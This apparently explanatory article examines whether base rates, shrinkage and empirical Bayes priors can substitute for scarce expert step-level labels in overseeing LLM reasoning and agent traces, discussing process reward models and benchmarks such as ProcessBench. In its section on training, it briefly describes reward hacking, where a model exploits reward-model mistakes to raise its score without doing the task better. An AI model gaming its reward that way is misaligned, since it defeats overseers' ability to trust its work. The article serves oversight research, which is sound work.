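# Can population-level priors replace scarce step-level labels in AI oversight?

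## What are step-level labels, and why are they scarce?

Large language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and agents built on them carry out tasks through long runs of tool calls. A correct final result does not prove that the steps behind it were sound, so people who supervise these systems often want step-level labels, which are judgments of whether each step is correct. These labels are expensive and scarce because they require someone who understands the subject, and models produce far more steps than such people can read. Much recent research tries to estimate whether a step is correct from knowledge about other cases, such as how often models err in a subject or what experts concluded about other problems. Researchers have not settled how much of the missing expert checking these estimates can replace.

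Suppose a model has to write 16/64 as a decimal and produces three steps:

1. The digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator of 16/64.
2. Cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4.
3. 1 divided by 4 is 0.25, so the answer is 0.25.

The answer is right, but step 2 is wrong because digits do not cancel. The same move would turn 16/62 into 1/2, when its value is about 0.26.

A *trace* is the sequence of reasoning steps or actions that a model produces on one task. A *step label* is a judgement that one step of a trace is correct or incorrect, and an *expert step label* is a step label from a qualified person. Here step 1 is labelled "correct" and step 2 is labelled "incorrect". An *outcome label* is a judgement of only the final answer or result, and for this trace it is "correct".

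Two kinds of model learn to predict such labels. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a whole trace, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step. The two can be almost identical inside. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, many ORMs compute a probability at every token (a word or piece of a word) and then pool these into one score, so the difference lies mostly in the training target. A PRM with yes-or-no labels typically learns by minimising

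$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th of $K$ labelled steps is correct and 0 if not, and $r_i$ is the PRM's probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the trace so far. An ORM that learns from final answers would take the 16/64 trace as a positive example from start to finish, cancelled digits included.

Traces like this are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read 3,400 model-written solutions to maths problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest, Olympiad-level set. The solutions came from open models of 2024 and earlier, so the exact rates are dated, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study. In *AgentProcessBench*, a collection of labelled runs by tool-using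 agents, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect, depending on the kind of task.

### Labelling up to the first mistake

Step 3 of the example is hard to label because its arithmetic is correct (one divided by four is 0.25), but the 1/4 itself was unjustified. ProcessBench gives a similar case, in which a solution computes x = 2 instead of x = 3 and every later step applies valid algebra to the wrong value. Annotators can reasonably disagree about whether those later steps are correct.

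Most datasets avoid the problem with a *first-error convention*, in which annotators look for the first mistake and don't judge later steps separately. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic comparison of ORMs and PRMs, asked annotators at DeepMind for the first major mistake, then counted that step and every later one as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, stopped labelling at the first mistake for two reasons. Stopping there kept the comparison with outcome labels clean, since both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct trace, and step labels add only the location of the mistake in a faulty one. It also limited the annotators' work, because a person without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to call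 a solution wrong.

The convention suits short traces that never recover from an error, but it suits current reasoning models much less well, since they often notice a mistake and go back. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three public PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was right, and in the other each solution contained an error that was later corrected. The best PRM accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second; the worst accepted 79% and 27%. Under their own labelling rules, steps that build on an error also count as wrong, until the trace corrects the error or starts afresh. Fan and colleagues use much the same rule for agents, but add a third label, neutral, for exploratory actions that neither help nor harm, since an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to try things.

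These refinements probably make the labels more accurate, but they also make annotation harder, because the annotator has to track which later steps depend on which earlier ones.

### PRM800K, and why it is hard to repeat

Uesato and colleagues worked with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 traces. OpenAI's PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, has about eighty times as many step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000, on 75,000 traces, after removing quality-control items and unfinished work. The problems came from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

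Labellers worked in two phases. In the first, they rated several alternative continuations at every step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it supplied only about 5% of the data. In the second, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first bad step. The team chose which solutions to show them, favouring those that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer. To join the second phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral.

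Labelling steps by hand is easier on the MATH dataset because the solutions are short, the answers are known, and many people can follow the algebra. It becomes difficult even within mathematics when the problems are harder. For ProcessBench, annotators with doctoral-level training hesitated over competition problems until the organisers gave them reference solutions. Three to five annotators labelled each trace, and the team discarded about 30% of traces because no three annotators agreed.

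In medicine the annotators have to be doctors. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 86 hospital physicians to validate reasoning traces into which language models had deliberately inserted errors. Two physicians independently labelled a subset and agreed on 84.7% of steps (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.69). In one example, as with the cancelled 6s, faulty reasoning leads to a correct answer. The trace includes a made-up blood-test result at step 5, relies on it in steps 8 and 9, and still arrives at the correct diagnosis of a rare tumour.

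Labeling steps in biology is also difficult because even specialists may not know the relevant facts. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) study questions such as whether suppressing one gene in a line of liver cells changes the activity of another. Their training set has 351,000 traces, which they consider impractical for experts to label. They also argue that a right answer reached through an invented pathway may be worse than an obvious failure, because researchers could spend months in the lab following it up.

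Agent traces are hard to label mainly because they are long. *Counsel* (2026) reports about 20 minutes of annotation per trace for customer-service tasks and 30 for data-analysis code, even though the annotators only reviewed errors that an AI judge had already flagged. At that pace, 75,000 traces would take 25,000 to 37,500 hours, or very roughly 12 to 19 years of full-time work for one person. Verdicts on computer-use runs are also slow to produce. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge such runs, took about 800 human hours to label and verify.

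More money would not fully solve this, because people who read the same long trace often disagree about where it went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer-science graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error in failed agent runs that averaged 156 steps. Two annotators picked the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an automated verifier agreed less with human labels on process than on outcome in all three settings it covers. Fan and colleagues' annotators reached 89.1% agreement on agent steps, but the runs were much shorter, and the annotators could consult official solutions and labels from three AI models. A single expert label on a long agent trace is therefore better treated as a noisy measurement than as the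 truth.

### What a PRM is for, and how ProcessBench scores one

PRMs are mainly used to select outputs when a model is answering and to provide reward during training (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*).

The simplest kind of selection is *best-of-N*, which samples N traces for a task and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to get one score per trace. If a PRM gave the three steps of the 16/64 trace probabilities of 0.99, 0.10 and 0.90, the trace would score about 0.09 and rank below almost any sound derivation. With 1,860 samples per problem, their PRM picked a trace with the correct answer on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for their ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

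In training, the PRM's scores become the reward, and the model learns to produce steps that score well. The PRM's mistakes then matter more, because the model can learn to exploit them. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a prominent reasoning model using rule-based checks of final answers, with no learned outcome or process reward model for reasoning tasks. The stated reason was to avoid *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

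Best-of-N results say only indirectly whether a PRM can find errors, because they also depend on the model that wrote the samples. ProcessBench tests error-finding directly. The scorer receives a trace and must either name the first wrong step or declare the trace clean. Let $a$ be the share of faulty traces in which it names exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of clean traces that it passes. The benchmark reports their harmonic mean:

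$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A scorer that accepts every trace has $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, so its harmonic mean is zero. Plain accuracy would have given it 35%, because 1,179 of the 3,400 traces are clean. A scorer that always marks the first step as wrong also gets zero, because it never accepts a clean trace. For other scorers, the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two accuracies. A scorer with 90% on clean traces and 30% on faulty ones gets 45%, while an ordinary average would give it 60%.

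On this test, a PRM usually flags the first step whose score falls below a threshold, which is 0.5 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). Because most steps in most traces are correct, a scorer that used only the average rate of correct steps would put every step above 0.5, accept every trace and score zero, even if its average were perfectly accurate. A higher score requires information that distinguishes one step from another.

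### Four forms of population-level prior

A *population-level prior* is an expectation about a step's correctness that comes from other cases and that someone holds before checking this step. The term is not standard in the literature, but many published methods fit it. They take four forms:

- Base rates, meaning how often steps of a certain kind are wrong, by subject, difficulty or position. In PRM800K about 73% of labelled steps are correct. In ProcessBench the first error tends to come early, often within the first four steps on the two easier problem sets. Base rates can be surprisingly competitive on coarse questions. When the task in LongRCA Bench is to name the agent role responsible for a failure, always naming the most frequent culprit for each source of tasks is right 40.3% of the time. The best of the five existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested managed 27.5%, and their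 own reached 51.1%. (The comparison flatters the base rate somewhat, because its frequencies come from the same traces it is scored on.)
- Labels from other tasks. A PRM that learned from labelled algebra and now scores a chemistry problem is carrying old verdicts over to a new case. In a weaker sense every PRM does this whenever it scores a trace from outside its training set.
- Agreement among similar steps. Chan and colleagues start from *weak labels*, which are cheap and error-prone labels from AI judges and similar sources. For each step they retrieve the 20 most similar steps from a bank of traces and measure how far the sources agree with one another on those neighbours. High agreement nearby counts as a sign that the label on this step is reliable too.
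- A pretrained model's judgement. A general language model has read a great deal of correct and incorrect reasoning, and a user can simply ask it to criticise a trace step by step. On ProcessBench, such prompted models outperformed the public PRMs of the time.

The forms overlap in practice. For example, a PRM normally starts as a pretrained language model, so its scores mix the second form with the fourth. The last three forms involve the text of the step itself, but they still count as priors because the knowledge they apply to that text comes from elsewhere, and nobody has yet verified the step.

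Unlike a population-level prior, an outcome label is evidence about the individual trace. In the hardest part of ProcessBench, 241 of the 1,000 traces are free of errors, so a trace picked at random has a 24% chance of being clean. That figure is specific to the benchmark, which deliberately includes equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. If the trace's final answer is known to be right, the chance rises to 48%. If the answer is known to be wrong, the chance falls to zero, because the benchmark excludes the rare traces with a wrong answer and no error that annotators could find. *Rollout labels* also use evidence about the individual trace. They estimate a step's correctness by continuing the trace from that step many times and counting how many continuations reach the correct final answer.

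The two kinds of information can conflict. The outcome label is evidence in favour of the 16/64 trace, but a teacher who has marked a few hundred pages of fractions would guess that step 2 is wrong before working anything out.

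## How should a prior be weighed against a few real labels?

Suppose experts label eight steps in a subject that nobody has labelled before, and find three correct. The raw rate is 3/8, or 0.375. In PRM800K about 73% of labelled steps are correct, so either the model is unusually bad at the new subject or the eight steps were an unlucky draw. If the subject's true rate were 0.73, three or fewer steps would be correct about 4% of the time. A reasonable estimate probably lies between 0.375 and 0.73.

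The standard way to choose a point in between is to treat the prior as a stock of imaginary labels. Let $m$ be the pooled rate, meaning the share of correct steps across other subjects, and let $\kappa$ be the *prior strength*, the number of real labels that the prior counts for. The prior contributes $\kappa$ imaginary labels, of which $\kappa m$ are correct. Adding $n$ real labels gives

$$\hat p=\frac{\text{correct labels}+\kappa m}{n+\kappa}$$

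With $m=0.73$ and $\kappa=20$, the estimate for the new subject is (3 + 14.6)/28, or 0.63. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls the raw rate towards the pooled rate. The eight real labels get 8/28 of the weight, or 29%. If the experts labelled 200 steps and still found 37.5% correct, the real labels would get 91% of the weight and the estimate would fall to 0.41.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The prior for the subject's true rate $p$ is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, with $a=\kappa m$ and $b=\kappa(1-m)$. If $k$ of $n$ independent labels are correct, their likelihood is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the result is another Beta distribution, with parameters $a+k$ and $b+n-k$. Its mean, $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$, is the shrinkage estimate. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process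 Reward Models* (2026) applies the same calculation to a single step, with $n$ rollouts in place of $n$ labelled steps, to find the chance that the step is unreliable even though $k$ of its continuations reached the right answer.

### Learning the prior strength from other groups

The pooled rate is easy to compute, but the right prior strength depends on how much rates differ between subjects. If the rates were nearly the same, eight labels should hardly move the estimate, but if they varied widely, the pooled rate would be a poor predictor of a new subject's rate.

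*Empirical Bayes* estimates both numbers from the other groups, so that nobody has to choose them in advance. Observed rates differ between subjects partly because the true rates differ and partly by chance, and the method subtracts the second part. Suppose each of the other subjects has 100 labelled steps, and their observed rates have a variance of 0.0113. Chance accounts for about 0.0019 of this, which leaves 0.0094 for real differences (a standard deviation of about 0.10). The prior strength is the average variance of a single label within a subject, $\sigma^2$, divided by the variance of the true rates between subjects, $\tau^2$:

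$$\kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}=\frac{0.188}{0.0094}=20$$

This approach is decades old. *EBPO* (2026), which uses it to stabilise reward estimates in reinforcement learning, credits it to Herbert Robbins and describes the 1961 James–Stein estimator as a special case. James and Stein showed that when three or more means are estimated from normally distributed data, shrinking the estimates together can lower their total squared error. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) notes that this guarantee does not directly cover the rewards used to train language models, because they are not normally distributed. Its method still moves each prompt's average reward towards the batch average, and moves it further when the prompts are alike. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the total error, so the estimate for an individual group can be worse than one based on that group's data alone.

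### When shrinkage helps and when it hurts

The raw rate has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. For shrinkage with a fixed prior, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSteer*, derive

$$\frac{n\,p(1-p)+\kappa^2(m-p)^2}{(n+\kappa)^2}$$

The first term in the numerator is sampling noise, and the second is bias from a pooled rate that is wrong for this subject. With eight labels, $m=0.73$ and $\kappa=20$, the errors are as follows.

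| True rate in the new subject | Error of the raw rate | Error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| 0.40 | 0.030 | 0.058 |

Shrinkage cuts the error about tenfold when the true rate is 0.70, but nearly doubles it when the true rate is 0.40. Setting the two formulas equal shows that shrinkage gives the smaller error when $(m-p)^2$ is less than $p(1-p)(1/n+2/\kappa)$. In this example, that holds for true rates between about 0.49 and 0.88.

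Which of these cases applies depends on whether the new subject is *exchangeable* with the others. Groups are exchangeable if, before seeing their labels, nobody has a reason to expect one of them to differ from the rest in a particular direction, so swapping their names would change no prediction. If the new subject is exchangeable with the others, a true rate of 0.40 would be very surprising, because it is more than three standard deviations below the average.

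The eight labels are some evidence of a lower rate, since three correct out of eight is about six times as likely at a true rate of 0.40 as at 0.70. But the prior makes 0.70 nearly a hundred times as plausible as 0.40 beforehand, so 0.70 remains much more plausible after the labels are counted. That is the right result if the new subject resembles the old ones, but a serious mistake if someone chose it for labelling because the model seemed to be doing badly there.

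Exchangeability can fail when problems differ in difficulty. Zheng and colleagues found that hidden errors were more common on harder problems, so an estimate for Olympiad problems shouldn't borrow freely from grade-school ones. The usual remedy is to pool only problems of similar difficulty, or to let $m$ depend on difficulty.

Shrinkage can still be useful when exchangeability does not hold exactly, because with only a few labels a mediocre prior can easily be better than none. In *AudioProcessBench*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled 23,497 steps of reasoning about sound recordings and found 41% of them wrong, so the rate of correct steps is 0.59, the middle row of the table. A prior from mathematics would be off by 0.14 but would still more than halve the expected error of an eight-label estimate. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because PRM800K's labellers stopped at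 the first mistake, whereas the audio labels also count as wrong any later step that adopts an earlier mistake as a premise.

### A prior for where the first error falls

Base rates can also depend on position. Let $\lambda_t$ be the risk that step $t$ contains the first error, given that every earlier step was correct. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the same kind of product for the chance that a run of $N$ steps has not yet failed:

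$$\Pr(\text{no error in } N \text{ steps})=\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t)$$

If each step has a constant 10% risk of error, an eight-step trace has no errors with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. The first error falls on step 1 with probability 10% and on step 8 with probability 4.8%. If we already know from a wrong final answer that the trace contains an error, these probabilities rise to about 18% and 8%. Even at a 1% risk per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below one half at 69 steps.

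If every step had the same risk of error, the first error would most often be at step 1, because a later step can hold the first error only if every step before it was right. Measured first errors tend to peak a little later. They cluster around steps 2 and 3 in AudioProcessBench, and *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found a peak at steps 3 to 5 in mathematical traces from 14 models. So the risk per step seems to rise at first, perhaps because opening steps often just restate the problem. First errors in the audio traces become much rarer after step 4, but this is hard to interpret because the median audio trace has only five steps and many have already ended by then.

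Errors also come in runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies tasks where a model must track a changing state, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one. The shrinkage formula assumes independent labels, so these runs affect it too. Eight labels from one trace probably carry less information about a subject than eight labels from eight traces, so the formula should give them less weight.

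For agents, the position prior suggests looking early in the run. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and record where the fault behind each failure originated. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, so a reviewer who read only the first fifth of each run would reach the origin of about half the failures, but might not recognise it. The location is also debatable. In 37 of the 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the origin before the step that people had marked as decisive.

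### Why a group rate cannot pick out the bad step

A prior that depends only on the group gives every step in the group the same score. If 73 of 100 steps from one subject are correct and each step is scored 0.73, the scores are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that 73% of the steps scored 0.73 are correct. But they are useless for finding the 27 incorrect steps. The *AUC*, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Every pair here is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A scorer that gave 0.3 to every correct step and 0.2 to every incorrect one would be badly calibrated but have a perfect AUC of 1.

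In best-of-N selection, all N traces answer the same question, so a prior based on subject or difficulty scores them equally and the choice is random. A prior that assumes a constant risk of error at each step breaks ties only by length, so the selector would always choose the shortest trace. At a 10% risk per step, a five-step trace scores 0.59 and an eight-step trace scores 0.43.

Group rates can still change verdicts when they combine with evidence about the step. Suppose a PRM gives a step a 0.60 chance of being correct in a subject where the base rate is 0.73. The prior odds are 2.70 to 1 and the final odds 1.5 to 1, so the step's text has multiplied the odds by 0.55. If the same evidence appeared in a subject with a base rate of 0.40, the probability would be 0.27, and a threshold of 0.5 would now reject the step. This matters for tests like ProcessBench that depend on a threshold.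 But the correction moves all scores in a subject in the same direction and leaves their order alone. (Correcting a scorer's average error with a small expert sample has the same limitation.)

Readers can easily miss this limitation in published results, because telling groups apart improves a scorer's result on a test that mixes them. Wang and colleagues describe an example from research on predicting agent failures. The reported AUC comes almost entirely from comparing runs of different tasks. Among runs of the same task, early predictions of which will fail are close to chance.

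### Shrinkage across raters and across agent tasks

PEBS, a method for adjusting a reward model's scores to individual raters, shows both the benefit and the limit of group-level shrinkage. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people had given to chatbot responses. Some people score generously and some harshly, and some use more of the scale than others. For each person Raj fitted a straight line from the reward model's output to that person's scores, then shrank its slope and offset towards the population average. A person's own fit gets the weight

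$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between people and $V$ is the sampling variance of this person's fit. For a simple average of $n$ labels, $V=\sigma^2/n$ and the weight becomes $n/(n+\kappa)$, as before.

On held-out ratings, a single line for everybody had a typical error (root mean squared) of 25.52 points. Separate lines for each person reduced it to 23.73, and shrunken lines to 23.33, 8.58% below the single line. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, so most of the gain came from the offsets. That part of the gain remained even when Raj scrambled the reward model's outputs, so it mostly reflects learning how generously each person rates. With around three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than the single line. It began to do better at five, whereas separate lines needed 20 to match the single line.

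Shrinkage did not change the accuracy of choosing the better of two responses, which stayed at 0.6834. Raj proves that it cannot, because a line with a positive slope never reorders one person's scores. Shrinkage lowered the average error but raised the error for 28.1% of the raters. Raj warns that the method pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which is a concern if they belong disproportionately to under-represented groups. Step labels could raise the same problem if a strict expert who has labelled only a few steps is the one who is right.

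The gains also depend on the reward model. On another dataset, where the groups were prompts and the scores measured coherence, the procedure lowered the error by 42% with a reward model built on Phi-3-medium but raised it by 171% with one built on Llama-3-8B.

EvoSteer applies shrinkage at several levels to train an orchestrator, a model that assembles a team of agents and repairs the team while it works. The training method judges each run against how often an untrained reference version succeeds on the same task, but it has only a few reference runs per task. Zhang and colleagues therefore shrink the average for each category of task towards the global average with a strength of 2. The category average feeds into the prior for the individual task with a strength of 4. This prior then counts for only half a run, so a single run on the task outweighs it by two to one. They set these strengths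 by hand, so this is hierarchical shrinkage but not empirical Bayes. They also leave out the run under evaluation so that its result does not affect its own baseline.

The low strength looks sensible because the broader average predicted so little. Before a run began, the average for the task's family predicted success with an AUC of 0.506, compared with 0.812 for the task-specific estimate. Replacing the measured baseline with a freely learned number lowered results by an average of 6.59 points across six benchmarks. The labels here are outcome labels, and before a run starts even the task-specific estimate can barely distinguish one run from another on the same task. Still, the comparison suggests that a prior's usefulness depends heavily on how narrowly it defines the group.

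### Letting the prior vary from step to step

A prior can rank steps if its mean depends on the step's text. A PRM already provides such a mean, learned from other problems, but usually not the number of real observations it should count for. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) adds this number with BetaPRM, which predicts a Beta distribution for each step. The distribution has a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which has the same role as the prior strength above. Suppose two steps both get $\mu=0.8$, one with $\kappa=4$ and the other with $\kappa=40$. If 4 of 16 continuations from each step succeed, the first estimate falls to 0.36 and the second only to 0.64.

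The training data records how many of 16 continuations from each step reached the right answer. A standard PRM learns to reproduce this fraction, treating 12 out of 16 as exactly 0.75. BetaPRM instead learns to assign high probability to the observed count, with an extra penalty for high concentration where its mean disagrees with the data. Both models therefore estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer from the step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct.

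Li and colleagues tested it on mathematical problems with images, choosing among 16 solutions to each. The selector took each solution's average score and subtracted a penalty for every uncertain step. Accuracy was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model. Detection of incorrect steps hardly changed, differing by −0.57 to +1.16 points on a test with human step labels. So the second number seems to help mainly by showing which high scores to distrust. It also helped to decide when to stop sampling. A version that stopped once one solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise resampled from doubtful steps, used 17% to 34% fewer tokens with slightly higher accuracy.

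*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that BetaPRM does not account for a second source of error. If a strong model wrote the continuations used to make the training labels and a weaker model is now solving the problems, the scores will be too high, however confident the PRM is. The paper's BayesianPRM trains several scoring heads on one model and weights them equally at first. A small network, trained on held-out data, then shifts weight towards the heads that are more reliable for the current step. A final adjustment shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. This adjustment is a simple population-level prior, because it applies a general expectation of overestimation to steps that nobody has checked.

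Calibration was measured by the Brier score, here the mean squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the success rate over 16 continuations. BayesianPRM lowered this score from 0.209 to 0.173 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 54.96% to 56.50%, compared with 54.32% for a simple majority vote. In this comparison, BetaPRM had a worse Brier score (0.225) than the standard PRM but selected better solutions (55.65%), so better calibration does not necessarily mean better selection.

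BayesianPRM's accuracy gains are modest. Removing either of its two adjustments lowered accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.1 points on each benchmark, and results varied by roughly that much between training runs. The calibration gains are clearer, as BayesianPRM had a lower Brier score than the standard PRM on all four benchmarks.

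## What can the final outcome reveal about single steps?

Outcome labels are easy to collect wherever a program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but they don't locate the mistake. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, while naming the first mistake in an eight-step trace can take three bits ($\log_2 8$). The remaining information has to come from other sources, such as new continuations of the same trace or a population-level prior, which is what a model has learned from many other traces.

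### Rollout labels and their noise

Math-Shepherd, a widely copied method from 2023, used rollout labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, describe two versions. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the $j$-th of $N$ continuations from a step reaches the right answer and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{hard label}=\max_j c_j,\qquad \text{soft label}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j$$

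A ten-step trace with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting such data takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model (ORM).

Both labels depend on whether the model can still reach the right answer, which can differ from whether the step is correct. If a step is wrong but one continuation in ten corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer, eight continuations will give the step a hard label of "correct" with probability $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. A correct step has the same chance of that label if the problem is so hard that only one continuation in ten succeeds from there. More continuations would not separate the two steps, because their success rates are the same. In the 16/64 trace, nearly every continuation from step 2, "cancelling the 6s leaves 1/4", will end at 0.25, so the step gets a good label however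 many continuations the model writes.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K's test set. The two matched on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Calling every step correct would match about 73% of PRM800K's labels overall, although the test subset may have a different mix. Larger models did not produce more accurate labels. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter general model were 63.1% accurate, compared with 65.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, perhaps because the larger model recovers from more mistakes.

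PRMs trained on these labels tend to be too lenient. Xie and colleagues trained one that passed 92.7% of the error-free traces in the grade-school part of ProcessBench but located only 33.2% of the errors. In one trace, it gave a score of 0.89 to a step that treats 481 (13 times 37) as prime.

Xie and colleagues tried two remedies. First, a language model checked whether each successful continuation had explicitly corrected the step in question. If so, the continuation counted as a failure for that step. Second, they trained a PRM on the cleaned labels, replaced each label that differed strongly from the PRM's score with that score, and trained again. The average ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the first remedy and to 57.4 with both.

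The second remedy is a population-level prior because it replaces the evidence about one step with what the PRM has learned from other steps. It should work well when the labelling errors are scattered. But if continuations nearly always recover from a certain kind of bad step, the PRM will learn to score that kind of step as correct. Its scores will then agree with the wrong labels, and the remedy won't correct them.

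### Copying the outcome to every step

A cheaper method gives every step the outcome label of its trace. This sounds crude because it marks correct steps as incorrect when a later step goes wrong. At a constant 10% risk of error per step, an eight-step trace that contains an error has on average about three correct steps before the first error, and all of them are mislabeled.

But the rest of the original trace is a continuation of each step, so a copied outcome is a soft rollout label with $N=1$. A model that trains on enough copied outcomes learns to predict the same chance of success that repeated continuations would estimate. It averages over similar steps in different traces, whereas rollouts average over several continuations of one step. Its score is therefore a population-level prior, and like a rollout estimate, it measures how likely a step is to end well, which is not the same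 as whether the step is correct.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, add a way for the model to discount doubtful labels. For each step it predicts three probabilities, $p^r$ for right, $p^w$ for wrong and $p^b$ for a *buffer* class, which sum to one. If the copied label is "correct", the loss is

$$-\log\left(p^r+b\,p^b\right),\qquad b\sim\text{Bernoulli}(p^b)$$

and if it is "incorrect", $p^w$ replaces $p^r$. When $b=1$, probability in the buffer counts as agreement with the label, so the model can avoid committing itself on an ambiguous step. If $b$ were always 1, the model could put everything in the buffer and have no loss at all, which is why $b$ is random. The last step has no buffer and gets extra weight in the loss.

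FreePRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 28.9, and one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. Sun and colleagues call the rollout-trained model "fully supervised", but no person had checked its labels, so the comparison with PRM800K is more informative.

Most of the gain seems to come from the special treatment of the last step. In tests with 20% of the training data, the score was 28.5 with neither the random factor nor this treatment, 34.3 with the random factor alone, and 49.1 with both. This makes some sense because the outcome label is least noisy for the last step. But the results are erratic. The full method's score fell to 41.7 with 40% of the data and was 46.4 with 80%, so differences of a few points between methods of this kind probably don't mean much.

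### Training through the weakest step

A failed trace usually has at least one bad step, but some of its steps may be good. *Learning Discriminative Process Reward Models without Step Labels* (Kim, Liu and Wei, 2026), a workshop paper, builds this assumption into training. Its process reward model (PRM) scores every step, an *aggregator* combines the scores into one, and the loss compares only the combined score with the outcome label. The aggregator must be sensitive to low scores, such as the minimum, product or geometric mean.

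The product shows how this directs the training towards particular steps. Let $r_i$ be the score of step $i$ and $P=\prod_i r_i$. For a failed trace the loss is $-\log(1-P)$, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of $r_i$ is

$$\frac{P\,(1-r_i)}{1-P}$$

Only the factor $1-r_i$ differs between steps, so the step with the lowest score gets the strongest downward push. If three steps score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, the second gets 80% of the total push. If the aggregator were a minimum, the second step would get all of the push.

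The model's early guesses therefore matter a lot. If a correct but unusual step starts with the lowest score in a failed trace, training will lower that score further, and only other traces, where similar steps led to right answers, can raise it again. Successful traces have a different problem, because training raises the scores of all their steps, including the cancelled 6s. Kim, Liu and Wei report competitive results for guiding search and on PRM benchmarks.

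### FRACTAL: outcome labels with explicit priors

*FRACTAL* (Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a method from Google DeepMind, combines an aggregator with explicit priors about each step. This gives an unusually direct test of whether such priors add anything to outcome labels.

The set-up comes from *multiple-instance learning*, where the training items come in bags and only the bags have labels. Here a solution is a bag and its steps are the items. Let $a_i$ be the model's score for step $i$ and $y$ the label of the whole solution. A solution is correct only if all its steps are, so the *bag loss* compares $y$ with the lowest score:

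$$L_{\text{bag}}=\text{CE}\left(y,\ \min_i a_i\right)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the loss that PRMs with yes-or-no labels normally use.

The *point prior* is an expected score for each step, computed before any training. Makhija and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the step and the question, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1:

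$$p_i=\tfrac12\left(1+\cos(x_i,u)\right),\qquad L_{\text{point}}=\text{CE}(p_i,a_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the step and $u$ that of the question. The *pair prior* is an estimate of the chance that two steps have the same label. It comes from the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between their embeddings:

$$p_{ij}=\tfrac12(1+\rho_{ij}),\qquad L_{\text{pair}}=\left|p_{ij}-a_ia_j\right|\cdot\left|p_{ij}-(1-a_i)(1-a_j)\right|$$

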